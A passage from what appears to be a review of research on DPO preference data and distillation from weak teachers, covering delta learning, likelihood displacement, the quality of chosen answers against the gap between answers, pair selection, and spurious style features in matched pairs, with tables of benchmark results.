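Reversing $u$ doesn't change the formula's result. With $u = (-1, 0)$, the new gradient is still (4.5, 4). The sign matters only during a warm-up, when the method holds back updates that go against the small model's change. After that, the small model only indicates which changes are important, and the checker determines their direction. The difference between two weak models could therefore be useful here even if it pointed the wrong way.

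Park and colleagues compared the methods on AIME problems, logic puzzles and string puzzles, with 4B teachers and 8B students. Each trained student's score is an average over five points in training, so it depends on how fast the student learned as well as on its final result.

| Training | Average of three tasks | Uses an answer checker for the student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | – |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.4 | Yes |
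| Direct distillation | 45.7 | No |
| Feng and colleagues | 37.8 | No |
| Yu and colleagues | 49.2 | No |
| Park and colleagues | 60.8 | Yes |

The 4B teachers averaged 44.0, far above the untrained students, so this comparison tests small teachers, not weak ones. Students can gain much more by copying these teachers than by copying those in Feng and colleagues' experiment, which may be why their method did worse than direct distillation. Park and colleagues used the original papers' settings for the two competing methods, and other settings might suit these tasks better. Their own method also uses the checker, so its lead doesn't mean it extracts more from the same difference.

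A test with a less trained teacher is more informative about weak supervision. After 60 steps of reinforcement learning, the 4B teacher solved only 29% of the logic puzzles, but the student it guided solved about 88%, well above what reinforcement learning alone achieved.

The method can do little when the student almost never succeeds. A 1.7B student wrote so many invalid answers that the checker usually gave every answer in a group the same reward, which left no gradient for the method to enlarge. The student stayed below 20% with this method, while direct distillation reached 40.5%.

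An irrelevant difference between the two weak models can also mislead the student. On a puzzle called Color Cube, the small model had learned to write much shorter answers during its training, so the difference contained a strong preference for brevity. The student's answers quickly became shorter, and its accuracy stalled at 52.5%. Park and colleagues then measured the difference from step 30 of the small model's training, after most of the shortening had happened. With that one change, the student reached 89.5%, because both models in the comparison now wrote short answers and the preference for brevity largely cancelled out.

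### Comparing each token with a stronger and a weaker teacher

In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (November 2026), Hou, Zhao and colleagues found a more drastic failure in Yu and colleagues' method. They applied it to a 3B Llama student, using the difference between 8B and 1B Llama models. The student had to answer questions about a passage or say that the passage contained no answer. Its exact-match accuracy fell from 54.2% to 3.4%.

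Most of the loss in accuracy came from the trained student starting its output with a round bracket instead of the required angle bracket. The 8B model gave this wrong opening an average probability of 1.25%, but the artificial teacher gave it 71.1%. The ratio of the stronger model's probability for a token to the weaker model's can become very large when the weaker model's is close to zero, even if the stronger model's is also low. When Hou and colleagues ignored the formatting error, accuracy was still only 34.7%, so the format was not the only problem.

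The paper's own method uses the difference only for tokens where the student's probability lies between the two teachers' probabilities, at least 0.05 from each. If the stronger teacher gives a token 0.7, the student 0.5 and the weaker teacher 0.2, training raises the student's probability. If the two teachers' probabilities are swapped, training lowers it. The loss excludes all other tokens, which also limits the effect of very large ratios.

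This avoids the formatting failure, and the Llama student reached 69.0%, compared with 67.4% for the best form of ordinary distillation. But the method needs a teacher better than the student. In the multiplication example above, the student gives "56" a higher probability (0.80) than either small model does, and gives the other two tokens lower probabilities than either does, so it would learn nothing from that example.

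Hou and colleagues justify the rule with a theoretical model in which the three language models share the same good and bad reasoning tokens but assign them different probabilities. The rule picks the right tokens if the stronger teacher gives the good tokens the most probability, the weaker teacher the least, and the student an amount in between. These assumptions exclude the shared-mistake problem, because they rule out bad tokens that the stronger teacher prefers.

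In mathematics, they measured how many of 173 competition problems a student solved at least once in 16 attempts. A 1.5B student with JustRL-1.5B as its stronger teacher solved 77.5%, compared with 75.1% for the best ordinary distillation, a difference of four problems, and 72.8% for Yu and colleagues' method. With Qwen3 models, the lead over the next-best method was a more convincing 13 problems. On Omni-Math, a separate set, Yu and colleagues' method did better with the 1.5B student, 25.5% to 23.8%, and slightly worse with the Qwen3 student.

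Hou and colleagues tested raising and lowering probabilities separately. With the 1.5B student, raising them alone solved 76.9% of the competition problems, one problem fewer than the full method. This result doesn't isolate the weaker teacher's contribution, since its probabilities also determine which tokens to raise. A version with the same loss but no weaker teacher would be a better test, but their ablations don't include one.

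## How good must the answers be, and how far apart?

Improving the chosen answer usually also widens the quality gap between the two answers, so the chosen answer's quality and the gap are easy to confuse. A pair scored 3 and 2 out of 5 has the same gap as a pair scored 5 and 4, but a much worse chosen answer. Developers can build good pairs from weak models if the gap matters most, but they still need strong models if the quality of the chosen answer matters most.

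### Gains level off as the gap widens

Geng and colleagues varied both the quality of the answers and the gap between them, using seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They made one dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of models, with the larger model's answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap is the difference between two models' average scores. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset with DPO and tested it on the same 11 benchmarks as before.

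The student's average score rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fits the same curve, although its developers built it very differently. The delta learning theorem predicts that gains keep growing with the gap, so it does not explain the plateau.

One dataset, whose chosen answers came from Qwen 1.5B, did worse than its gap would suggest. Geng and colleagues suspect that this model was too weak compared with the student. To study the quality of chosen answers directly, they grouped the datasets by the model that wrote those answers and took the best result from each group. Better chosen answers helped up to about the student's own level, but further improvement added little. Taking the best result favors the 72B model, which had six datasets while the 3B model had only two, so the small difference between them is more convincing.

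SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more as that model got stronger. Even so, DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. The student had already trained on answers from people and strong models, so further SFT may have had less to add.

Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse than it was before training. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The answers in these pairs are very good and close in quality. This combination is hard to avoid on a scale that stops at 5, because Qwen 3B already averages 3.98.

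### When two good answers both become less likely

During training on these two datasets, both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this effect, called likelihood displacement, caused the damage. If both answers are much better than the student's own, making them less likely discourages good behavior.

Razin and colleagues produced displacement by using DPO to train models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one word as each answer. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that gained most. Displacement was harmless in other cases. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" replaced it.

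The explanation is in the vectors that a model uses to represent its output tokens. Training subtracts the rejected token's vector from the chosen token's, and other tokens gain more probability the further their vectors point along this difference. Suppose the chosen token is "No" at (2, 0) and the rejected token is "Never" at (3, 1), where the first coordinate measures negation and the second emphasis. The difference is (−1, −1). Its dot product with "Yes" at (−2, 0) is 2, and its dot product with "Nope" at (2, 0) is −2. Training therefore favors "Yes" over "Nope", even though both answers in the pair were negative.

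For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = h_c \cdot h_r - \|h_c\|^2$$

Here $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. If $h_c$ is (3, 1), a rejected answer with $h_r = (4, 1)$ gives a score of 3, and one with $h_r = (1, 2)$ gives −5. The researchers trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores differing between groups, and in every model the groups with higher scores showed more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

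The damage can be serious in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two models answer unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train each model to prefer its refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

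Displacement could plausibly explain the harm from the two Qwen datasets, but the evidence is incomplete. Geng and colleagues do not compare the falling probabilities with those in the successful runs. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high CHES scores often have longer rejected answers, but the weak pairs in the Tülu experiments also had longer rejected answers and still improved the student.

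Wrong labels may have contributed, because when two models are almost equally good, the larger one often writes the worse answer. But labels that are right only half the time should mostly cancel out, so they would better explain why a model failed to improve than why it got worse.

### The case for better chosen answers

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but argues that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines how well DPO works, and that the rejected answers matter much less.

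Pan and colleagues base part of their argument on the formula for DPO's optimum, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $(p_c/p_r)^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model writes the rejected answers and $\beta = 1$, the trained student reproduces the distribution of the chosen answers. They take this as a reason not to expect a student to become much better than its chosen answers.

The formula does not set such a limit in general. Suppose the student and the rejected answers are right 76% of the time and the chosen answers 80% of the time. The formula then gives the student an accuracy of 80% with $\beta = 1$ and 97% with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Pan and colleagues used in their experiments.

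They also prove that DPO cannot make a good answer more likely if it never appears in the training pairs. The proof assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately. In a real network the same parameters produce every answer, so "Yes" could gain probability in Razin and colleagues' experiment without appearing in the pair.

A third result is more useful. It covers training in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current student keeps writing new rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

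$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answers, and the second keeps the student close to the reference model. To a first approximation, the rejected answers have no effect, because lowering each answer's probability in proportion to how often the student writes it leaves the probabilities unchanged after rescaling them to sum to one. In an experiment on UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8. The two were within a point on the other four benchmarks. This result does not apply to delta learning, where a different, weaker model writes the rejected answers.

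The main experiments use scores from a reward model to sort five answers to each prompt into tiers. The table shows the results for about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. The untrained student scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.8 on GSM8K.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average gap in reward score | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 79.0 |
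| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 79.3 |

The third and last rows have similar gaps, but the student trained on better chosen answers scored 8.7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. When the chosen answers were the best ones, making the rejected answers worse also steadily raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval.

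A second experiment separates the quality of the chosen answers from the gap more carefully. With a gap of about 3.5, raising the average score of the chosen answers from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers the same and widened the gap from 1.9 to 3.5, the student gained only 1.4 points. In another such comparison, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8 points.

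Another experiment put the student's own answers into 10% of the pairs. In each of these pairs, the student's best answer out of eight replaced either the chosen or the rejected answer, depending on its score. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the other chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

### Can both studies be right?

Both studies used the same student, so the choice of student cannot explain their disagreement. They built small gaps differently, which may explain part of it. Pan and colleagues ranked the answers to each prompt, so the chosen answer in their tiers had the higher score even when the average gap was small. Geng and colleagues labelled answers by model size, so a small average gap probably came with many wrong labels. Widening the gap in their study therefore also made the labels more accurate.

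The two studies may also have tested different ranges of quality gaps. If all of Pan and colleagues' gaps are larger than the gap at which Geng and colleagues found a plateau, both studies imply that making the rejected answers worse should add little. The published scores can't be compared to check this, because the studies use different scoring scales.

Many UltraFeedback answers come from older models, and the lower tiers of chosen answers may be worse than what the student already writes. If so, both studies' results imply that better chosen answers would help. Scoring the student's own answers with the same reward model would show how they compare with each tier.

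The choice of benchmark also makes a large difference. The same improvement in chosen answers added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues' averages over 11 benchmarks would hide most of such an effect, because a gain of 8.7 points on one benchmark adds only 0.8 points to the average.

These differences do not fully explain the conflict. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the original Tülu 3 data had better chosen answers than the weak Qwen pairs, yet the model trained on it scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than the one trained on the weak pairs. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, scores on that benchmark kept rising as the chosen answers improved, up to the best tier. One possible reason is that a reward model picked their best answers, and it may rate answers similarly to the model that judges AlpacaEval 2.

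For now, a developer probably needs chosen answers at about the student's level and a clear gap in quality between them and the rejected answers. Chosen answers of higher quality are still worth having for open-ended chat, but less so for arithmetic.

### Wider gaps for reasoning models

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested delta learning on Nemotron-8B, a model that reasons at length and already solves 91.2% of MATH-500 problems. They trained it on two kinds of solution pairs for mathematics problems. In the strong pairs, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both solutions, and the one with the correct final answer was chosen. In the weak pairs, s1-7B's solution was chosen over that of the smaller s1-3B without checking the answers.

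DPO improved the student by similar amounts with both kinds of pairs. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions also helped, but SFT on s1-7B's solutions made the student worse. This is a fairly clean test of weak teachers because s1-7B scores below the student on six of the seven mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2024, s1-7B scores 18.5% and the student scores 61.0%.

A strong teacher may still have something to add, despite the similar results. DeepSeek-R1 wrote both answers in the strong pairs, so much of what makes its solutions good was in the rejected answers too. The student also had little room to improve on the easier benchmarks, which makes any two methods look more alike.

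Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and tried six models, from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B, as the source of chosen answers. Stronger models hardly changed the student's results in mathematics but steadily improved its results in science and programming, which were not in the training data. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, scored each solution from 1 to 5 on five aspects of its reasoning, including step coherence, or whether each step follows from the one before. The gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected answers grew from 0.96 points with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B.

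Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement outside mathematics to the wider gap. But each time they widened the gap, they also improved the chosen answers, so we can't tell which change helped. Nemotron-49B scores 77.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, compared with the student's 57.7%, so the student may have learned from the quality of Nemotron's solutions. The gap in step coherence was also almost the same for the three strongest chosen models, between 2.00 and 2.08. A better test would keep the chosen answers fixed and change the model that writes the rejected ones.

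### Why can preferring wrong answers help?

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the student learns from the correctness of the final answers. Nemotron-4B wrote several solutions to each of 3,500 problems, and the researchers combined them into four kinds of pairs. The mathematics score is the average of seven benchmarks.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
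| No preference training | – | about 71.1 | about 56.7 |
| Right | Wrong | 73.0 | 57.3 |
| Right | Right | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9 | 57.1 |
| Wrong | Right | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.6 |

All four kinds of pairs improved the student's mathematics, including those that taught it to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. This is surprising because swapping the labels of a pair exactly reverses the first DPO update. If preferring right answers helps because they are right, preferring wrong ones should hurt about as much.

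We can roughly separate the two effects by assuming that both runs used the same solutions and that swapping the labels reverses the effect of correctness. The effect of correctness is then half the difference between the two results, or at most 0.55 points. The remaining gain, between 1.35 and 1.9 points, does not depend on which answer is labeled "better".

These four runs do not establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that much of the learning signal is in the quality of the reasoning. If the wrong solutions happened to contain better reasoning than the right ones, preferring the wrong ones could help, but preferring the right ones should do harm. Instead, preferring the right ones gave the best result.

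Most of the gain more likely comes from something both runs share. DPO might, for example, make the student finish more of its solutions, whichever answer is labeled as preferred. Some of the gain could also be luck, because Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run. If they chose it by scores on the same benchmarks, every run would look somewhat better than the untrained student. Training on the same solutions with random labels would show how much improvement comes from DPO itself.

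Labels can still matter. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels on answers from two Llama models of different sizes, the student got worse. Lee and colleagues' pairs came from a single model, so the two solutions may have differed little except in the final answer. Labels may also matter more outside mathematics. On science questions, training the student to prefer wrong answers to right ones left its performance unchanged. The two kinds of pairs in which the rejected answer was wrong worked best, but only by about half a point.

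### Training on fewer pairs

Since the pairs in a dataset differ in quality, a developer may be able to discard most of them. Lee and colleagues ranked 16,500 pairs, in which s1-32B's solution was chosen over s1-3B's, by the gap in each of the five aspects of reasoning. Training on just the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps improved the student by up to 2.3 points on hard mathematics problems. With 5,000 pairs, the student did about as well as with all 16,500. On the hard problems, it scored 60% with the full set and within 0.65 points of that with each selected set.

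Selecting by step coherence gave the best or nearly the best results most consistently. But the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in step coherence overlapped by 87% with the pairs that had the largest gaps in overall strategy, so it is hard to say which aspect matters. Lee and colleagues compare the selected pairs with the full set, but not with 5,000 random pairs, which might have worked just as well. The selection also depends on a judge with 120 billion parameters, which brings back the strong supervision that delta learning was meant to avoid.

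Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps instead. They define the gap as the difference in implicit reward between the two answers, which measures how strongly a preference-trained model separates them. DPO weights each pair's update by $\sigma(-\text{gap})$. The weight is 0.5 when the gap is 0, 0.12 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4, so the model learns little from a pair it already separates well. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) uses the same argument to recommend better rejected answers.

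Qi and colleagues computed the gaps with one trained model, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the 10% of pairs with the lowest values. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores for four preference datasets.

| Dataset | 10% with the lowest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

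The selected pairs did as well as the full dataset or better, but so did a random tenth of the pairs in two of the four cases, or very nearly so. The advantage of selection over random choice was about one point. (These scores are not comparable with those of the other studies, since the untrained student scored only 2.6 here.)

The method was less successful for reward models, where the full dataset gave a better overall score in three of the four cases. With the Skywork data, accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. Training on a random tenth of the data gave a similar 63.4%, so the drop was probably due mainly to having too few pairs.

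The argument about weights does not fully explain why the selection works. At the start of DPO the student equals its reference model, so every pair has a gap of zero and the same weight. The small gaps come from the model used to select the pairs. Qi and colleagues also rank gaps by their signed value, so a pair with a gap of −3 comes before one with a gap of 0. The lowest tenth may therefore include many pairs where the selecting model ranks the rejected answer higher. Such a pair is informative if the model is wrong, but harmful if the label is wrong.

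A pair can have a small implicit gap but a large gap in quality, for example when the chosen solution is correct and the rejected one contains an error that the model has not learned to detect. Such pairs should be especially useful. If both gaps are small, the answers are nearly tied, and the pair risks displacement when the answers are also similar by Razin and colleagues' measure. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues for pairs whose chosen answer is substantially better, because they give a clearer signal relative to the noise, and it removes pairs where a reward model disagrees with the label.

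The best size of gap may also depend on the training settings. *ξ-DPO* (2026) uses a variant of DPO whose adjustable margin sets how far apart the two answers must be before a pair counts for less. Data with small gaps needed a milder margin than data with large gaps, and too strong a margin on small-gap data made the student repeat itself. Pan and colleagues used the same settings for all their DPO datasets, so some of the smaller differences they found between datasets may reflect how well each one suited those settings.

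## Are pairs from closely matched sources more informative?

A student model can learn different things from two preference pairs with the same quality gap. Suppose the answers in one pair are identical except for a wrong step in the rejected one. In the other pair, the rejected answer has the same wrong step, but the chosen answer is also twice as long, has bold headings and opens with a compliment. The label marks only which answer is better. In the first pair, the wrong step is the only difference that could explain the label. With the second, the student can lower its DPO loss just as well by writing longer answers, adding headings or flattering the user.

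This is the argument for matching, which means building pairs whose answers differ in as little as possible apart from quality. Other researchers prefer the strongest possible contrast, as *Differential Information Distribution* notes. "Matched" can also mean four different things:

| What matches | Example | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One model answers each prompt twice, and a judge ranks the answers | Only what varies from one attempt to the next |
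| The family | Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | Ability, length and style |
| The strength | Two models with equal benchmark scores | Everything except average quality |
| The student's own writing | The student writes one or both answers | Almost anything, if the student writes only one |

Delta learning pairs models from the same family. Researchers call answers "on-policy" when the current student writes them.

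### When style predicts the label

In October 2026, Curci and colleagues worked out how strongly a difference in style can compete with a difference in quality. Take a spurious feature, such as headings, that appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and a share $p_r$ of the rejected ones. Someone who sees nothing but the headings can guess that the answer with headings is the chosen one, and toss a coin when both answers or neither have them. (If headings are more common in rejected answers, the guess goes the other way.) The guess is right with probability

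$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose that 90% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones have headings, independently of each other. Only the chosen answer has headings in 63% of pairs (0.9 × 0.7), and only the rejected answer has them in 3% (0.1 × 0.3). The other 34% are ties, and a coin flip is correct for half of them. The total accuracy is 63% + 17% = 80%, which matches the formula.

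The same formula works for features the student should learn, such as correctness. In the pairs that Sun and colleagues checked, the chosen answers were correct only somewhat more often than the rejected ones, so correctness predicts the label only about 57% of the time on search questions and 53% on reasoning problems. If the larger model also used headings as in the example, they would predict the label much better than correctness does. Headings are also easy to learn, as shown by the student that ended up with 81 per answer.

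Matching sources on strength alone is therefore a poor approach. If two generators solve 80% and 78% of the problems, correctness predicts the label 51% of the time, but their styles can differ as much as those of generators of very different strength.

More data from the same two generators doesn't remove the bias, since every new pair repeats it. An average over the whole dataset can also hide it. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 90% of its mathematical answers and 10% of its programming answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both models use headings half the time, so headings appear unrelated to the label. But a student model can distinguish mathematics from programming, and within each subject headings predict the label 90% of the time.

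Matching is meant to make the chosen and rejected generators in each pair use a feature, such as headings, equally often. Pooling many generators instead lets differences between them cancel across pairs. If the chosen generator uses headings 60 points more often in half of the pairs and 40 points less often in the other half, the average difference is 10 points, and headings predict the label 55% of the time. Pooling works only for features unrelated to quality across the pool. If better models generally write longer answers, length still predicts the label however many models contribute.

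### Single pairs compared with judged data

Curci and colleagues tested this with the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a one-billion-parameter student. The original answers came from many models, and a language model judged them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from two models in the same family, labelling the larger model's answer as better. The table shows the change in the student's average score on four benchmarks and compares the answers' lengths.

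| Source of the pairs | Change in student's average | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | +4.80 | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 | 81% | 524 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 | 82% | 510 |
| OLMo2 32B over 1B | −0.44 | 44% | −8 |
| Gemma2 27B over 9B | −0.53 | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo2 7B over 1B | −0.88 | 48% | 0 |

The five single pairs averaged −0.14. The judged data improved all six other students, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. The Qwen3 4B and 0.6B pair raised three of those students by at most 1.6 points and lowered the other three by up to 3.0.

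Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma families, the paired models clearly wrote answers of different lengths. But length can't explain the poor results, because the OLMo2 pairs had almost no difference in length and still did worse than the Qwen3 pairs. The experiments also used the version of DPO that divides each answer's implicit reward by its length.

They then looked for differences in formatting by recording 11 features of each answer to the GSM8K problems, such as bold text, bullet points and the symbols around the final answer, and training a simple classifier on them to tell chosen from rejected answers. They did this for two pairs of generators, an OLMo2 pair and one they picked to show how extreme the problem can be. The AUROC was 0.83 for one pair and 1.00 for the other, so formatting alone could separate the answers perfectly in one dataset. They did not run the classifier on the judged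 data, which would have shown how much of this is specific to data from a single pair of generators.

Students also learned to tell chosen from rejected answers much more easily with single pairs, where the share of training pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher implicit reward was about 27% higher. Curci and colleagues infer that the students exploited differences in style, since their benchmark scores did not rise to match. But a 32B model's answers may also be easier to tell from a 0.6B model's because they are much better.

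The researchers tested the formatting explanation indirectly. They sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on instruction following, arithmetic and programming. For each prompt, they paired models from two different tiers and labelled the higher tier's answer as better, again without a judge. Averaged over four students, the gain was 1.0 points, compared with 0.4 for single pairs and 2.5 for the judged data. Diversity therefore closed a little more than a quarter of the gap between single pairs and judged data.

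Even that advantage came entirely from IFEval, which tests instruction following. The nine-model data raised IFEval scores by 6.6 points, and single pairs raised them by 1.5. On the other six benchmarks, the average gain was 0.1 points with the nine-model data and 0.2 with single pairs. IFEval was also one of the three benchmarks used to sort the models into tiers, so the students may have improved because the top-tier models follow instructions well rather than because the pool was diverse.

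### Why did single pairs work for Geng and colleagues?

Geng and colleagues found that data from a single pair of weak generators worked as well as judged data for both Tülu-3-8B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT. The two studies used different students and different pairs of generators, and either difference may explain the conflicting results.

One difference is the direction of the length bias. In all three weak datasets for Tülu, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the students could not succeed just by writing more. Curci and colleagues also discarded answers that reached the length limit. This removed the endless repetition that may have made some of Geng and colleagues' rejected answers so long, so the students could not improve simply by learning to avoid it.

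The sampling settings may also have mattered. Curci and colleagues generated all their answers at a temperature of 0.2, which makes each model's most likely choices more likely. Suppose a single token decides whether an answer has headings, and at a temperature of 1 one generator picks that token 70% of the time and the other 40%. Headings then predict the label 65% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, the generators pick the token 99% and 12% of the time, and headings predict the label 93% of the time. A developer who uses a single pair of generators should probably sample at a higher temperature.

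Single pairs were also harder to train on. Learning rates that suited the judged data often badly damaged students trained on single pairs, so Curci and colleagues extended their search down to $10^{-8}$. Training at such a low rate barely changes a model, so some of the results near zero may only mean that the student did best at a setting where it learned very little.

The studies also used different tests. Geng and colleagues' largest gains were on MATH and AlpacaEval 2, and Curci and colleagues used no open-ended chat benchmark. Most of the students in Curci and colleagues' study were also finished chat models, which had less to gain from more preference training. That can't explain the result for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which gained 4.8 points from the judged data. Training this student on Geng and colleagues' best pair, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, would show whether the generators or the student caused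 the difference in results.

### Two answers from one model

If both answers come from the same model, neither has a distinct style. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) compared such pairs with pairs containing one answer from each of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using length-corrected AlpacaEval scores for two Llama students.

| Pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.6 | 14.2 |
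| Two answers from the student | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Two answers from Gemma | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Two answers from Mistral | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemma and Mistral, ranked by a reward model | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma always over Mistral | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The last two rows use the same answers. The reward model preferred Gemma's in about 70% of the pairs, but labeling Gemma's as preferred in every pair cut the smaller student's score in half, to below its score before training. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and the students trained with these fixed labels picked up such habits. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the smaller student did improve with the fixed labels, from 10.9 to 14.9.

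The comparison somewhat favors the same-model pairs, because Huang and Goyal built them from the best and worst of five answers, while the mixed pairs used one answer each from Gemma and Mistral. But the Gemma pairs differed less in reward on average than the mixed pairs and still produced better students, so selection doesn't fully explain their advantage.

Huang and Goyal propose measuring how much of the difference between two answers is useful:

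$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_c - r_r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are a reward model's scores, $e$ is the number of token edits that turn one answer into the other, and $p$ is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the untrained student. If $r_c$ and $r_r$ differ by 1, the numerator is 0.23. With $e = 80$ and $p = 19$, the pair's score is 0.0023. With 380 edits, it is about a quarter of that, because the same improvement comes with many more incidental changes.

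Across datasets, the score correlated with the student's improvement at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. Using the score to choose pairs from existing answers also helped. With the mixed Gemma and Mistral answers, the smaller student rose from 20.0 to 24.5, although here the new method had several answers per model to choose from.

Similarity between paired answers helped only when they also differed in quality. When Huang and Goyal ignored the reward and chose the most similar answers, the larger student scored 14.8 instead of 22.4. Those pairs had few differences of any kind, useful or incidental.

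### A student's own answers in safety training

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found an even larger advantage for a student's own answers in safety training. They trained six students with seven or eight billion parameters on pairs for the same 10,000 prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4o rated a student's answers to 100 harmful requests as fully harmful.

| Chosen and rejected answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B | Average of six students |
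|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own, ranked by a reward model | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14% |
| Pool of 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22% |
| Original answers, labelled by people | 27% | 25% | 41% | 26% |
| Pool of six models of similar size, ranked by a reward model | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the student's | 56% | 52% | 66% | 54% |
| Larger model's answer over the student's | 50% | 62% | 68% | 55% |

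Using GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones left the students far less safe than using their own. Much of this gap may come from always labelling GPT-4o's answer as the better one. The students already had some safety training, so both answers in many pairs may have been refusals, and the students would then have learned little from those pairs except GPT-4o's style. It is fairer to compare the three datasets in which a reward model ranked the answers. There, training on the students' own answers beat training on answers from the pool of 11 models by only 8 points.

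That lead also depends on the measure. By Wang and colleagues' cruder measure, which looks for standard refusal phrases, the pool of 11 models did at least as well as the students' own answers for every student. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, because a student can give a harmless answer without using a standard refusal phrase.

Wang and colleagues also measured how easily a linear classifier could tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the students' almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Students were safest when trained on pairs that were moderately easy to separate. A student may be able to lower the loss by learning style alone if the pairs are too easy to separate, while the labels may be nearly random if they are too hard.

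The researchers could not identify which feature the students exploited. One student gave harmful answers 51% of the time after training on pairs in which the chosen answer was the one people had preferred in the original dataset and the rejected answer was the student's own. The rate was 49% when the researchers equalized the average lengths, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equal relevance. With 100 test requests, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so any of these changes could be due to chance.

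The source of the answers barely affected scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU. These benchmarks mostly use multiple-choice questions, and preference training of any kind barely changed the scores, so the results are weak evidence of how matching affects written answers.

### Making one answer worse on purpose

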